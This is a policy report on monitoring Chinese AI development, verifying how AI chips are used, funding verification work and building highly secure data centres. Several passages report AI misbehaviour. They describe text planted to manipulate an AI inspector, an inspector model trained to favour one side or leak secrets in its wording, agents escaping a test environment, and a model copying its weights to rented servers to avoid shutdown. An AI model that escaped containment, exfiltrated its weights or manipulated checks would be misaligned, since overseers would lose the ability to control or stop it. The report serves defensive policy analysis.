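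The organisation's main product would be warning analysis. Analysts decide in advance which signs would come before an event, direct collection towards those signs and alert officials when enough appear. IFP wants warnings when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk, when someone is evading chip controls and when a developer is ignoring its commitments on risk. For automated research, the signs might include a developer's own compute use growing much faster than its customers', or a strong model that it keeps for internal work. Each can have an innocent explanation, so analysts should agree beforehand on how many signs justify an alert.

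The timing of a warning matters because the time to act on it can be short. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. That left about four months to strengthen American computer systems.

Wider access to raw reports makes a leak more likely. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 2% with 200 people and 18% with 2,000. A leak could get a source in China imprisoned or killed, which would make other people less willing to talk. The agencies could reduce the danger by removing names and other identifying details before they share a report, and by recording who opens it. However, analysts need some of those details to judge whether the source is reliable.

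### The 2026 intelligence bills

Each year the intelligence committees write a bill that authorises the agencies' spending and changes their duties. The Senate committee sent its bill for fiscal 2027 to the full Senate in May. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), it would provide more resources to recruit intelligence officers and collect intelligence on US adversaries. The House committee passed its own bill on 20 July. The previous year's bill became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025), and this year's could take the same route.

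Neither committee's public summary includes IFP's joint organisation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a task force on Taiwan that would coordinate warnings of Chinese military aggression. Congress could set up a similar body for AI. The White House could also create the joint organisation without Congress. IFP suggests using a classified memorandum, in which case the public might never learn that the organisation existed.

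The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require intelligence assessments before two kinds of decisions. The Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and Congress a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. The assessment would have to cover how quickly the agencies could detect chips leaking to other countries. The same 90-day requirement would apply before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. This could prevent a careless deal, but it could also cause a three-month delay to an urgent agreement to limit automated research, unless the agencies had started the assessment during the talks.

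The House Intelligence Committee (2026) focuses more on the agencies' own use of AI. Its bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work and create a chief AI officer for all the agencies. It would also improve how they collect and share open-source intelligence, which matters for a country whose developers publish so much. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that Congress dropped the House's open-source intelligence reforms from the previous year's law, and that the new bill's unclassified text contains no figure for the added AI funding.

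The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027. The share spent on tracking Chinese AI is secret, but even 0.01% of the total would be about $8 million, nearly as much as CAISI's entire appropriation.

### Helping developers resist spies

The agencies also have a defensive job. The more research AI can do, the more a foreign government gains by stealing a company's model or training method, and the company may not notice the theft.

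*Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an office the company used for highly confidential meetings. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, strong protection for model weights would not have helped, because the device was there to record conversations, and a defence aimed only at Chinese spies might not have caught it.

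IFP wants the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to track spying on American developers and help the developers improve their defences. The developers would monitor the use of their software more closely, restrict who can see which secrets and add physical surveillance. The agencies would also help run operations that feed spies false information. The defences would have to work against AI agents as well as people.

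Some of these measures have drawbacks for safety. If each team sees only its own part of a project, fewer people understand the whole, which makes it harder to pass a comprehension audit or notice a dangerous plan. False research results planted for a spy could also mislead the company's own staff, or an AI agent that reads the same files.

The U.S. Senate bill would start with a three-year pilot at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which would have 180 days to set it up. The Center would remove sensitive details from intelligence about foreign threats and share the rest with developers that could keep it secure. A developer could use the information only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity. The Center could not use the pilot to set rules for AI development or exclude a company because of its political views. The ban on political exclusion would matter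 to Anthropic because it has quarreled with the administration.

Developers would also share information with the US government, because they can see how foreign governments misuse their models. Frudd describes an Anthropic report which found that Iran had used the company's models to track US Navy ships.

The Senate Intelligence Committee "repeatedly heard" that the government was not doing enough to talk to leading AI companies about foreign spies. Its report directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to write a joint strategy for briefing the companies, and recommends giving leading companies and researchers faster security clearances or one-time access to secrets. The bill would also create a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, which could help protect any incident reports the department collected.

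Finally, the bill would treat companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as arms of a foreign government under the economic espionage law, which would make theft easier to prosecute. Prosecutions might deter future thefts, but they would not recover secrets already taken out of the country.

### Secret estimates and domestic surveillance

Outsiders can't check an estimate if its evidence is secret, and US intelligence agencies have made serious mistakes before, as in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If the agencies overestimate Chinese progress, officials could abandon reasonable safeguards, and if they underestimate it, officials could slow American companies just as a rival catches up.

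In September, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, rejected calls for a pause because other countries were still developing AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He may be right, but he now oversees the estimates that would support or undermine his argument. The intelligence agencies could publish ranges for Chinese compute without revealing their sources, and outside researchers could then compare those ranges with commercial satellite images. The House Intelligence Committee's bill might make that comparison harder, because it would enforce limits on public releases by imagery companies under government contract.

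Clayton's two jobs also raise a civil-liberties problem. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the head of intelligence will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The U.S. Senate bill would state that the director has no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no internal security functions.

That would not stop a company from volunteering information. A search for spies inside a frontier developer could cover employees' messages, foreign researchers' contacts in their home countries and customers' conversations with a model. It could also expose an employee who was talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The pilot would give the agencies no new power to collect intelligence on Americans, and its managers would have to consult a civil-liberties officer, who works in Clayton's office. But whatever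 a company handed over would be exempt from public-records laws, so the people concerned might never learn that their information had been shared. The pilot's managers would have to report to Congress on whether its privacy safeguards were adequate, but not until 90 days before the three-year pilot ended.

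## How the use of AI chips can be verified

Satellite images and power estimates can show that a foreign data centre is running, but usually not what its chips are doing. Compute verification would let the operator prove to an outsider what the chips are doing. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of automated research, each government would want evidence from inside the other's data centres, because it would expect the other to cheat if it could do so unnoticed.

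A full declaration of how a company uses its compute would give verifiers complete evidence, but it would reveal the company's model weights and algorithms (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). It could also expose customers' data, which passes through the same chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that in some futures this information would be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

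A government can enforce rules on its own companies without new technology, because it can threaten legal action. The Institute for Progress thinks a reliable agreement between rivals made today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It describes four technical methods that could make more targeted agreements possible. None is mature, and even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. In the table and below, the operator runs the chips and the verifier checks them.

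| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Power or current readings taken outside the chip | Likely type of work | Disguised work | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Secure reporting | The chip's own record of its code or activity | Signed report | Tampering with the chip or its readings | Limited versions already in AI chips |
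| Re-running a sample | Log of the work, with its code and data | Match or mismatch | Work missing from the log | Tests on running models; designs for the rest |
| AI inspector | Sensitive company records | Short verdict | Misleading records and manipulation of the inspector | Early concept |

### Metering power

During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, work out how the model should change, and update it. Chips that are only running a finished model skip the last two steps, so they draw electricity in a different pattern. A verifier can measure this pattern with its own sensor, without relying on the operator's software.

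In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

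The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier developed using only the other three. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. Even a developer who escaped detection would have lost 28–69% of its training speed by using these disguises.

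An operator might disguise its cheating in a way that no classifier had been trained to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require the verifier to guess the disguise. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chip, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

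That false-alarm rate would be hard to manage at scale. If 10,000 chips each set off an alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would have more than 1,100 alarms an hour to investigate. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was idle for most of the test. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, so harmless software that the operator forgot to declare would set one off too.

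The recordings are the system's weak point. If they leave out a kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. It is worse if an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the system may then treat training as normal and miss it later, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recording and to test the monitor with work they know to be training.

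A meter on a building's power supply could detect AI training, and would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm. In the simulation, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only about two readings a second.

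A 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute window would give an honest operator almost three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues cut this to about one false alarm per thousand days by combining evidence from a whole day. The best disguise they found still escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a small training test, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, which would take away much of the advantage a developer hoped to gain by cheating. However, these detection rates come from simulated power data, and some ordinary work has a rhythm similar to that of training.

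Better meters also threaten secrecy more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. An operator would therefore prefer a slow meter at the edge of the building, while the verifier would want a fast one on every chip.

### Secure reporting from the chip

A chip could also show a verifier which program it is running without revealing the model or the customers' data. Confidential computing runs the program inside a protected part of the chip, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read its data. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

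*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 the most relevant version, because it protects the AI chip itself. Most confidential computing still runs on ordinary processors, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The H100 version could protect work on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA planned wider support in a later generation, so newer chips may have eased this limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends using the technology only for small checks until production-ready protection is available for whole clusters.

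A chip could report what it is doing as well as which program it has loaded. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine chip models, its classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the most difficult disguised work. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed monitoring method cited in the paper adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

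Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. When nobody disguised the work, the classifier caught about 99% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are secretly training a model. A single round of checks would flag about 99 of them, along with about 300 chips doing other work, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, perhaps by re-running the work.

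The readings are also worthless if the operator can fake them. Software controlled by the operator normally reads the counters, and it could send old readings from permitted work while the chip did something else. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Signed readings would help only if both governments trusted the chip that signed them.

That trust would be difficult to establish. A government might suspect that a foreign chipmaker had kept a copy of the signing keys, or that somebody had altered the chip during design or manufacture. A software update can't repair such tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Signed reports could still be useful for simpler jobs, such as helping to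 confirm a chip's location for export controls.

### Re-running a random sample

A verifier who distrusts the operator's hardware can have some of the operator's work repeated elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure in which the operator logs what its chips have done. The verifier picks an entry, and the operator sends the code, model and data to a separate data centre that both sides trust. That data centre repeats the work and reports only whether the result matches the log. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without examining every receipt.

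The operator must not be able to rewrite the log once it knows which entries the verifier has chosen. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It would compute a short fingerprint of all the traffic, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier would keep the hashes, and if it later asked about one, the operator would have to produce stored data that matched it. A passive optical splitter would let both sides watch the hashes leave, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

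The number of checks depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to detect. The formula is the same as for comprehension audits. If a share *v* of the work breaks the rule and the verifier checks *n* randomly chosen pieces, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*.

If 1% of the work breaks the rule and the verifier makes 300 random checks, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table shows how many checks the verifier needs when violations are rarer or more common.

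| Share of work that breaks the rule | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total amount of work, which makes sampling attractive for large sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each check repeated one chip-hour of work, 3,000 checks would use about 0.004% of that. But 0.1% of the site is still 100 chips, and a verifier worried about smaller amounts would need many more checks.

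A cheat would attack the assumptions behind the formula:

- **The log is complete.** The verifier can't pick work that the operator never wrote down.
- **The sample is unpredictable.** An operator that could guess the choices would keep only those entries honest.
- **The pieces are of similar size.** If one of 10,000 logged jobs is an enormous forbidden training run, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including it. Picking random chip-hours instead of jobs solves this.
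- **Every check works.** If a check recognises only half the violations it meets, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Metering could help with the first of these by revealing that a chip was busy when it was logged as idle.

The formula also applies to false accusations. If a check wrongly reports a mismatch 1% of the time, an honest operator has a 95% chance of at least one false accusation in 300 checks. To keep that chance at 5%, the error rate per check would have to be below about 0.02%.

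Such a low rate is hard to achieve because repeating an AI computation rarely gives exactly the same result. Tiny rounding differences, for example from the order in which a chip adds numbers, can change a model's answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same question produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next word.

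Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by having the operator and verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens (word fragments that a model produces) then matched exactly. Their method could distinguish the declared model from a compressed copy almost perfectly using 300 tokens. The method adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the operator produced it. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

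These results cover running a model. Training is harder to repeat, because the verifier needs the model from the start of the chosen segment and the exact data used in that segment, and because a single training step may be spread over thousands of chips.

A more rigorous cryptographic alternative, called a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, but these proofs currently take far too long to produce. Karvonen and colleagues describe a system that took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a fairly small model.

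### An AI inspector

Some questions can only be answered by reading a company's sensitive records. A human inspector could read them but might take what they learned to a rival, as an embedded evaluator might. IFP suggests using a trusted AI system instead. It would read the records, return an answer such as "the agreement was not breached" and then have its memory wiped.

In such an inspection, the two governments might first agree on a model, a question and a set of possible answers. The operator would then load its experiment plans, code and agent logs onto a sealed computer, where the model would read them, and only the answer would leave the room. Confidential computing could help show that the agreed model was running, and rerunning the model to reproduce a sample of its answers could show that nobody had tampered with them.

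The operator chooses what the AI inspector reads, so it could leave out incriminating files or plant text that manipulates the model into giving the wrong verdict. IFP expects such attacks and the defences against them to keep evolving in response to each other. The side that supplied the model might have trained it to favour that side, or to reveal secrets through its choice of words. Restricting the model to fixed answers would limit leaks, but a verifier could still learn a lot if it could ask thousands of yes-or-no questions.

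IFP gives no accuracy figures for AI inspectors, and the method needs the most testing of the four. A trial could give the model records from companies that had secretly broken a mock agreement and from companies that had kept it, then count how many violators it caught and how many honest companies it wrongly flagged. IFP proposes using several methods together and checking whether their results agree, which helps most if the methods fail for different reasons. A power meter and an AI inspector share few weaknesses, but an inspector running on a compromised chip would fail along with the chip's signed reports.

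### Which claims could be checked

**Training or serving customers.** The evidence that a claim can be verified is strongest here, since several independent tests could tell the two uses apart on real chips. A rule that a certain data centre may only serve customers could therefore become practical fairly soon. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, would complicate such a rule because it consists largely of running the model, as serving customers does. A verifier would have to decide in advance how to classify it.

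**Total compute.** Counting the chips at a site gives an upper limit on how much computation it can do in a given time. If a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations a second, it would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. An operator could split a larger run between sites, so the verifier would have to add up the compute at all of them.

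It is harder to find out how much of that ceiling the operator used. The energy needed for one operation depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and the numbers being processed, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy used per operation varied by a factor of two on NVIDIA's A100 chips, even within a single number format. Someone reading the power meter could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of a chip's normal capacity, and could not rule out hidden work of up to 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs faster.

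If the verifier re-ran the declared work to learn how much energy it should need, that upper limit would fall to 34%. But this works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking clock speed is ready for use. With further assumptions about the kind of work a cheat would hide, the limit falls to about 6%. A treaty that allowed only a small margin above the declared total could not rely on power readings alone.

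**Banned data.** Companies might agree not to train frontier models on certain data, such as research into making viruses more dangerous. A trusted facility could search the data from randomly chosen parts of a training run. If only 0.01% of the run's parts contained banned material, the facility would need to check about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding any. Searching everything would be more reliable but would mean sending the developer's entire dataset to the facility. According to IFP, research on proving what data a model was trained on is preliminary. Checks would also have to continue after the main training run, because someone could add the banned knowledge to the model later.

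Claims about automated AI research are the hardest to verify, because the computation doesn't reveal its purpose. Research agents look like the agents that customers run, and the experiments that research agents start look like any other small training run. A power meter could show that agents and training runs were active, but not whether an AI had chosen the experiments or whether the results would be used in the next model.

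The purpose of a computation may be clear from prompts, code and agent logs, so a verifier would need an AI inspector or some other way to examine them. Even a verifier that understood all of these records would face borderline cases, such as whether an agent that speeds up a company's database is doing AI research if both researchers and customers use the database. A rule about intentions would be even harder to verify. IFP gives the example of allowing reinforcement learning only if it aims to make models better aligned with human wishes, and says this "may be impossible to verify in principle".

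Negotiators could instead limit things that automated research needs. Agents have to test their ideas, so a ban on training at certain sites would stop many experiments there, although the agents could still write code and plan experiments for other sites. A cap on a company's own use of its models would be more direct. Inspectors might be able to check the cap roughly from network traffic, since answers to customers leave the data centre and most of a research agent's work stays inside. But low outgoing traffic could have an innocent explanation, and a company could send out meaningless traffic to hide its own use.

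A required safeguard may be easier to check than a ban. If an agreement required a monitoring program to review every action by a research agent, a signed report could show that the approved program was loaded, and re-running a sample of actions could show whether the program had reviewed them properly. Checking whether people understood the research would still take something like a comprehension audit.

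The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving a data centre unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. The results of automated research may also be easier to smuggle out than a stolen model. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, while the description of a better training method could fit in a few pages of text.

### Undeclared data centres

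All four methods depend on the verifier knowing where the chips are. At a secret site, the verifier can't install a meter, the operator can withhold the chips' reports, the log for re-running leaves out the chips' work, and an AI inspector receives no records. In the sampling formula, the share of violations among the entries the verifier can pick would be zero, so the chance of catching one would also be zero however many checks it made.

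Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that forbidden work might be hidden in an unknown building or in an undeclared part of a known one. Inspectors could search a known site for hidden rooms and cables. Intelligence agencies would have to find unknown buildings, and their estimates may be too uncertain to settle whether any exist. Even perfect checks on every chip that analysts can locate would not show how the rest are used.

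Secret sites would probably be a bigger problem for a rule on automated AI research than for a rule on frontier training. Frontier training needs so many chips that a secret site might be hard to supply and power without anyone noticing. Research agents could do useful work on far fewer chips, so a country could move its most sensitive experiments to a small undeclared site while its large data centres passed every check.

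## Paying for verification, secure data centres and defences

Most methods for checking AI chips are still experimental, and somebody has to pay to turn them into equipment that rival governments could rely on. Private investors have little reason to, because a tool for proving how chips are used would sell mainly to governments or companies that had agreed to limits, and none have done so yet. The Institute for Progress therefore considers the technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

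Investors fund verification that has customers. In March 2026 Axiom Math, a one-year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million to build AI that checks computer code for bugs, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Any company that lets AI write its software could use that product, but the 50 or so specialists in compute verification have no such market for their work.

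Hardware is also expensive. Testing a power probe or a tamper-proof seal requires attaching things to a machine and sometimes breaking it, which a cloud provider is unlikely to allow on rented chips. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. Three racks would use up most of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

### Six ways to spend the money

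IFP's August report recommends six ways to fund the work. Most of them have no published cost estimate.

| Tool | What it buys | When it suits | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-private consortium | Common goals, grants and help from companies' engineers | Several companies must agree on what to build | None |
| Shared test hardware | Chips that researchers can probe and break | Teams have ideas but no equipment | Over $3 million a rack; perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
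| Simple prizes | Better solutions to a problem with a clear score | Nobody knows which approach is best | $4.4 million in the main precedent |
| Adversarial contest | Tools that have survived attempts to cheat | Prototypes already work | None; each team needs a cluster |
| Pilot data centre | Evidence that the parts work together at a bearable cost | The separate parts already work | None |
| DARPA and NSF programmes | Secure prototypes from DARPA, basic science from NSF | The research is too risky or slow for industry | $1.5 billion over a decade for one NSF initiative covering many subjects |

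CAISI and industry would jointly lead IFP's proposed AI Verification Consortium. It would set targets and deadlines, give grants, and organise the hardware, prizes and pilot data centre. It would also tell diplomats which limits they could realistically check. A charity could run it alone, but IFP thinks rival AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. Officials also know better than a charity what an international agreement would need to verify. The new consortium would be separate from NIST's existing AI Consortium, which the agency has reorganised to develop new ways of measuring AI.

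In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to another federal project, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission for using AI in science, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this. One per cent of the total would be $24 million, perhaps enough for IFP's ideal cluster. But verification researchers need racks they can open, so credits for renting chips wouldn't meet their needs. Companies may also be less generous towards research that could one day be used to restrict them.

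### What prizes can and can't do

Prizes need little preparation because the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 already lets federal agencies hold prize competitions. A nonprofit may run the competition and supply the money, but the agency may not favour a company in return for a donation.

The main precedent is the ZPrize, which the cryptography company Aleo launched in March 2022 to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of checking calculations. Almost two dozen companies joined as sponsors (CryptoSlate, *Leading Web3 companies launch $7M challenge to advance zero-knowledge technology*). By December the organisers had received 32 submissions and awarded $4.415 million (Shakyawar 2022, *ZPrize Awards $4.4M To Foster Zero-knowledge Proofs*). Every entry had to be open source so that anyone could build on it. IFP puts the average speed-ups at 2.3 to 11.3 times, with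 gains of up to 150 times in one category.

A sponsor doesn't have to guess in advance which method will work. In a later ZPrize round worth $500,000, the organisers chose two winners with very different approaches, according to zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?*

Similar gains would help AI verification but would not be enough. At 11.3 times the speed, the 44-minute proof for a single token would still take almost four minutes. Reducing that to a tenth of a second would take more than four successive improvements of the same size, counting the first. ZPrize teams also worked on particular algorithms, and speeding up one part of a proof may speed up the whole proof by less.

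IFP suggests a second prize for inferring what a data centre is doing from its power, temperature and similar readings. Researchers can already do this well if nobody disguises the work, so the prize would have to reward systems that withstand disguise and tampering. The adversarial contest would pay people to invent the disguises needed to test these systems.

### A contest in cheating

In IFP's design, judges would pick a few teams from AI companies and national AI institutes and give each one a small cluster using less than 1 megawatt. The teams would make a mock agreement, for example to run models but not train them. They could install checking devices on one another's clusters if both sides consented. A team would win a prize by breaking the agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken it. The organisers would have to decide how much evidence counts as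 proof, as would two governments with a real agreement.

The hardware would be the main expense. A modern rack of 72 chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a cluster just under the 1-megawatt limit could hold seven racks. That cluster would cost more than $20 million, and equipping five teams would cost over $100 million, which is why IFP wants industry to contribute the machines.

No contest can fully imitate a hostile government. Contestants won't blackmail a technician or alter a chip in the factory, so the judges would have to consider such attacks without testing them. IFP accepts that the contest could not replace thorough testing by intelligence services.

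A pilot data centre would come next, because parts that work separately may slow a site down or interfere with one another when combined. IFP expects that a series of pilots will be needed, and wants US intelligence agencies to look for ways to evade the checks at each one.

### Project Vela and the research agencies

DARPA has paid for verification before. Under its earlier name, ARPA, it ran Project Vela to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first two Vela satellites were ready in time to reach orbit in October 1963, days after the treaty took effect, because ARPA had begun funding the research in 1959.

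In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion, and American experts never agreed on what had caused it. Verifying AI research will probably be harder, because experiments designed by AI lack the distinctive signal that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off.

IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes that let a company prove how it uses its compute without revealing its secrets. NSF would fund the underlying science, possibly through X-Labs, an initiative for technical problems that university and industry laboratories can't easily solve. NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion to X-Labs over the next decade, so Congress would not need to provide new money. But that averages only $150 million a year, shared among all the subjects X-Labs covers. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*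 (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, which may also make competition for NSF grants fiercer.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have announced money for the consortium, its test hardware, the prizes or the pilot data centre. In August, IFP was still asking DARPA and NSF to set up their programmes.

### Security levels for model weights

A government that wants more time to manage automated research also has to keep others from stealing the models that do it. A thief with the weights of a model that could run AI research alone could use it to train new models. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which maps 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A site at each level should be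 able to stop the following attackers, as well as those at the levels below:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies;
5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

Even the highest level is no guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

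No commercial AI data centre is close to Security Level 5, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). In an IFP essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, a company bears only part of the harm if, for example, a foreign government plants a hidden flaw in its model for use in wartime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may fall behind them.

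IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that it is simpler and cheaper to include security features when a data centre is built than to add them later. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards also don't adequately cover who can access checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that training runs regularly save so that they can restart after a crash.

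Better security standards are in development. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a level-5 standard and on RAND's standard for level 3. NIST has also drafted a security guideline for AI data centres. IFP wants CAISI and the NSA to write guidelines for levels 4 and 5, and the government to build a site that meets them.

### RAND's secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a level-5 site that would run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers would divide the site into strictly separate parts, connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. They would prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts worked as intended. Staff would have very limited physical access, and the software would not change.

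According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept site would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale one $277–345 million. RAND is highly confident that such a site could protect a model's weights for five years, and thinks engineers could build it with existing technology. Nevo expects full-scale level-5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre would protect a model's weights because the files are so large. If the weights fill one terabyte and the site can send out 10 kilobytes a second, enough for well over a thousand words of answers, copying them all would take more than three years. The limit would protect research ideas much less, since a few pages of them could leave in about a second.

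The same limit would make the site useful for testing dangerous models. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July, they were still running on the company's servers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it noticed. IFP worries that a future model might copy its weights to rented servers, where nobody could reliably turn it off. A model that broke out of its test environment at RAND's site would have few connections to the outside, and copying its weights through them would take years.

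The site would be less useful for automated research itself. A research agent has to change software and train new models, and RAND's design allows neither. Testers could give a model coding problems or ask it to plan experiments, but they could watch it run a full research project only at a site that also allowed training.

Companies could also move a finished model there if they found it was more dangerous than expected. That would help only if nobody had already stolen it from the less secure data centre where the developer trained it and stored its checkpoints.

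### Why high security and full verifiability conflict

Verifiers want sensors, records and access, each of which gives attackers another way in. Power readings that reveal training can also help an attacker recover parts of a model, so a security engineer would try to hide them. Somebody could tamper with the devices that record traffic on every cable. Inspectors need access to a building that almost nobody is supposed to enter. The AI models running in the data centre might also exploit these weaknesses.

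IFP therefore recommends separate sites for the pilot verifiable data centre and the secure one, with as much verification in the secure site as its security allows. It thinks adding meters and other checks to existing commercial data centres should not make their security much worse, because it is already so far below level 5.

Mutual inspection would be harder to negotiate with two sites, although the engineering would be easier. The United States might keep its most dangerous models in the building that foreign inspectors could check least, and China could do the same. Each government's secure site would look to the other much like an undeclared data centre. Negotiators could allow a few such sites if their power supplies were too small for large-scale research. These sites could still test dangerous models, and a meter outside the building could confirm the power limit without giving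 inspectors access to the chips.

### Cyber and biological defences

Better defences would raise the level of AI capability that society can withstand. If hospitals and power companies could fix software flaws within hours, a model good at finding them would do less damage, and officials could set a higher threshold for pacing. IFP argues that Anthropic's Mythos need not have prompted government restrictions if infrastructure had been highly secure and repairs fast.

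One of IFP's cyber proposals, "The Great Refactor", would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors hackers exploit. IFP's report gives no price. If each line cost $1 to translate and test, 300 million lines would cost $300 million, about as much as RAND's larger secure data centre. At 10 cents a line, they would cost $30 million. Testing might account for most of the cost, because a bad translation could break software that banks or hospitals depend on.

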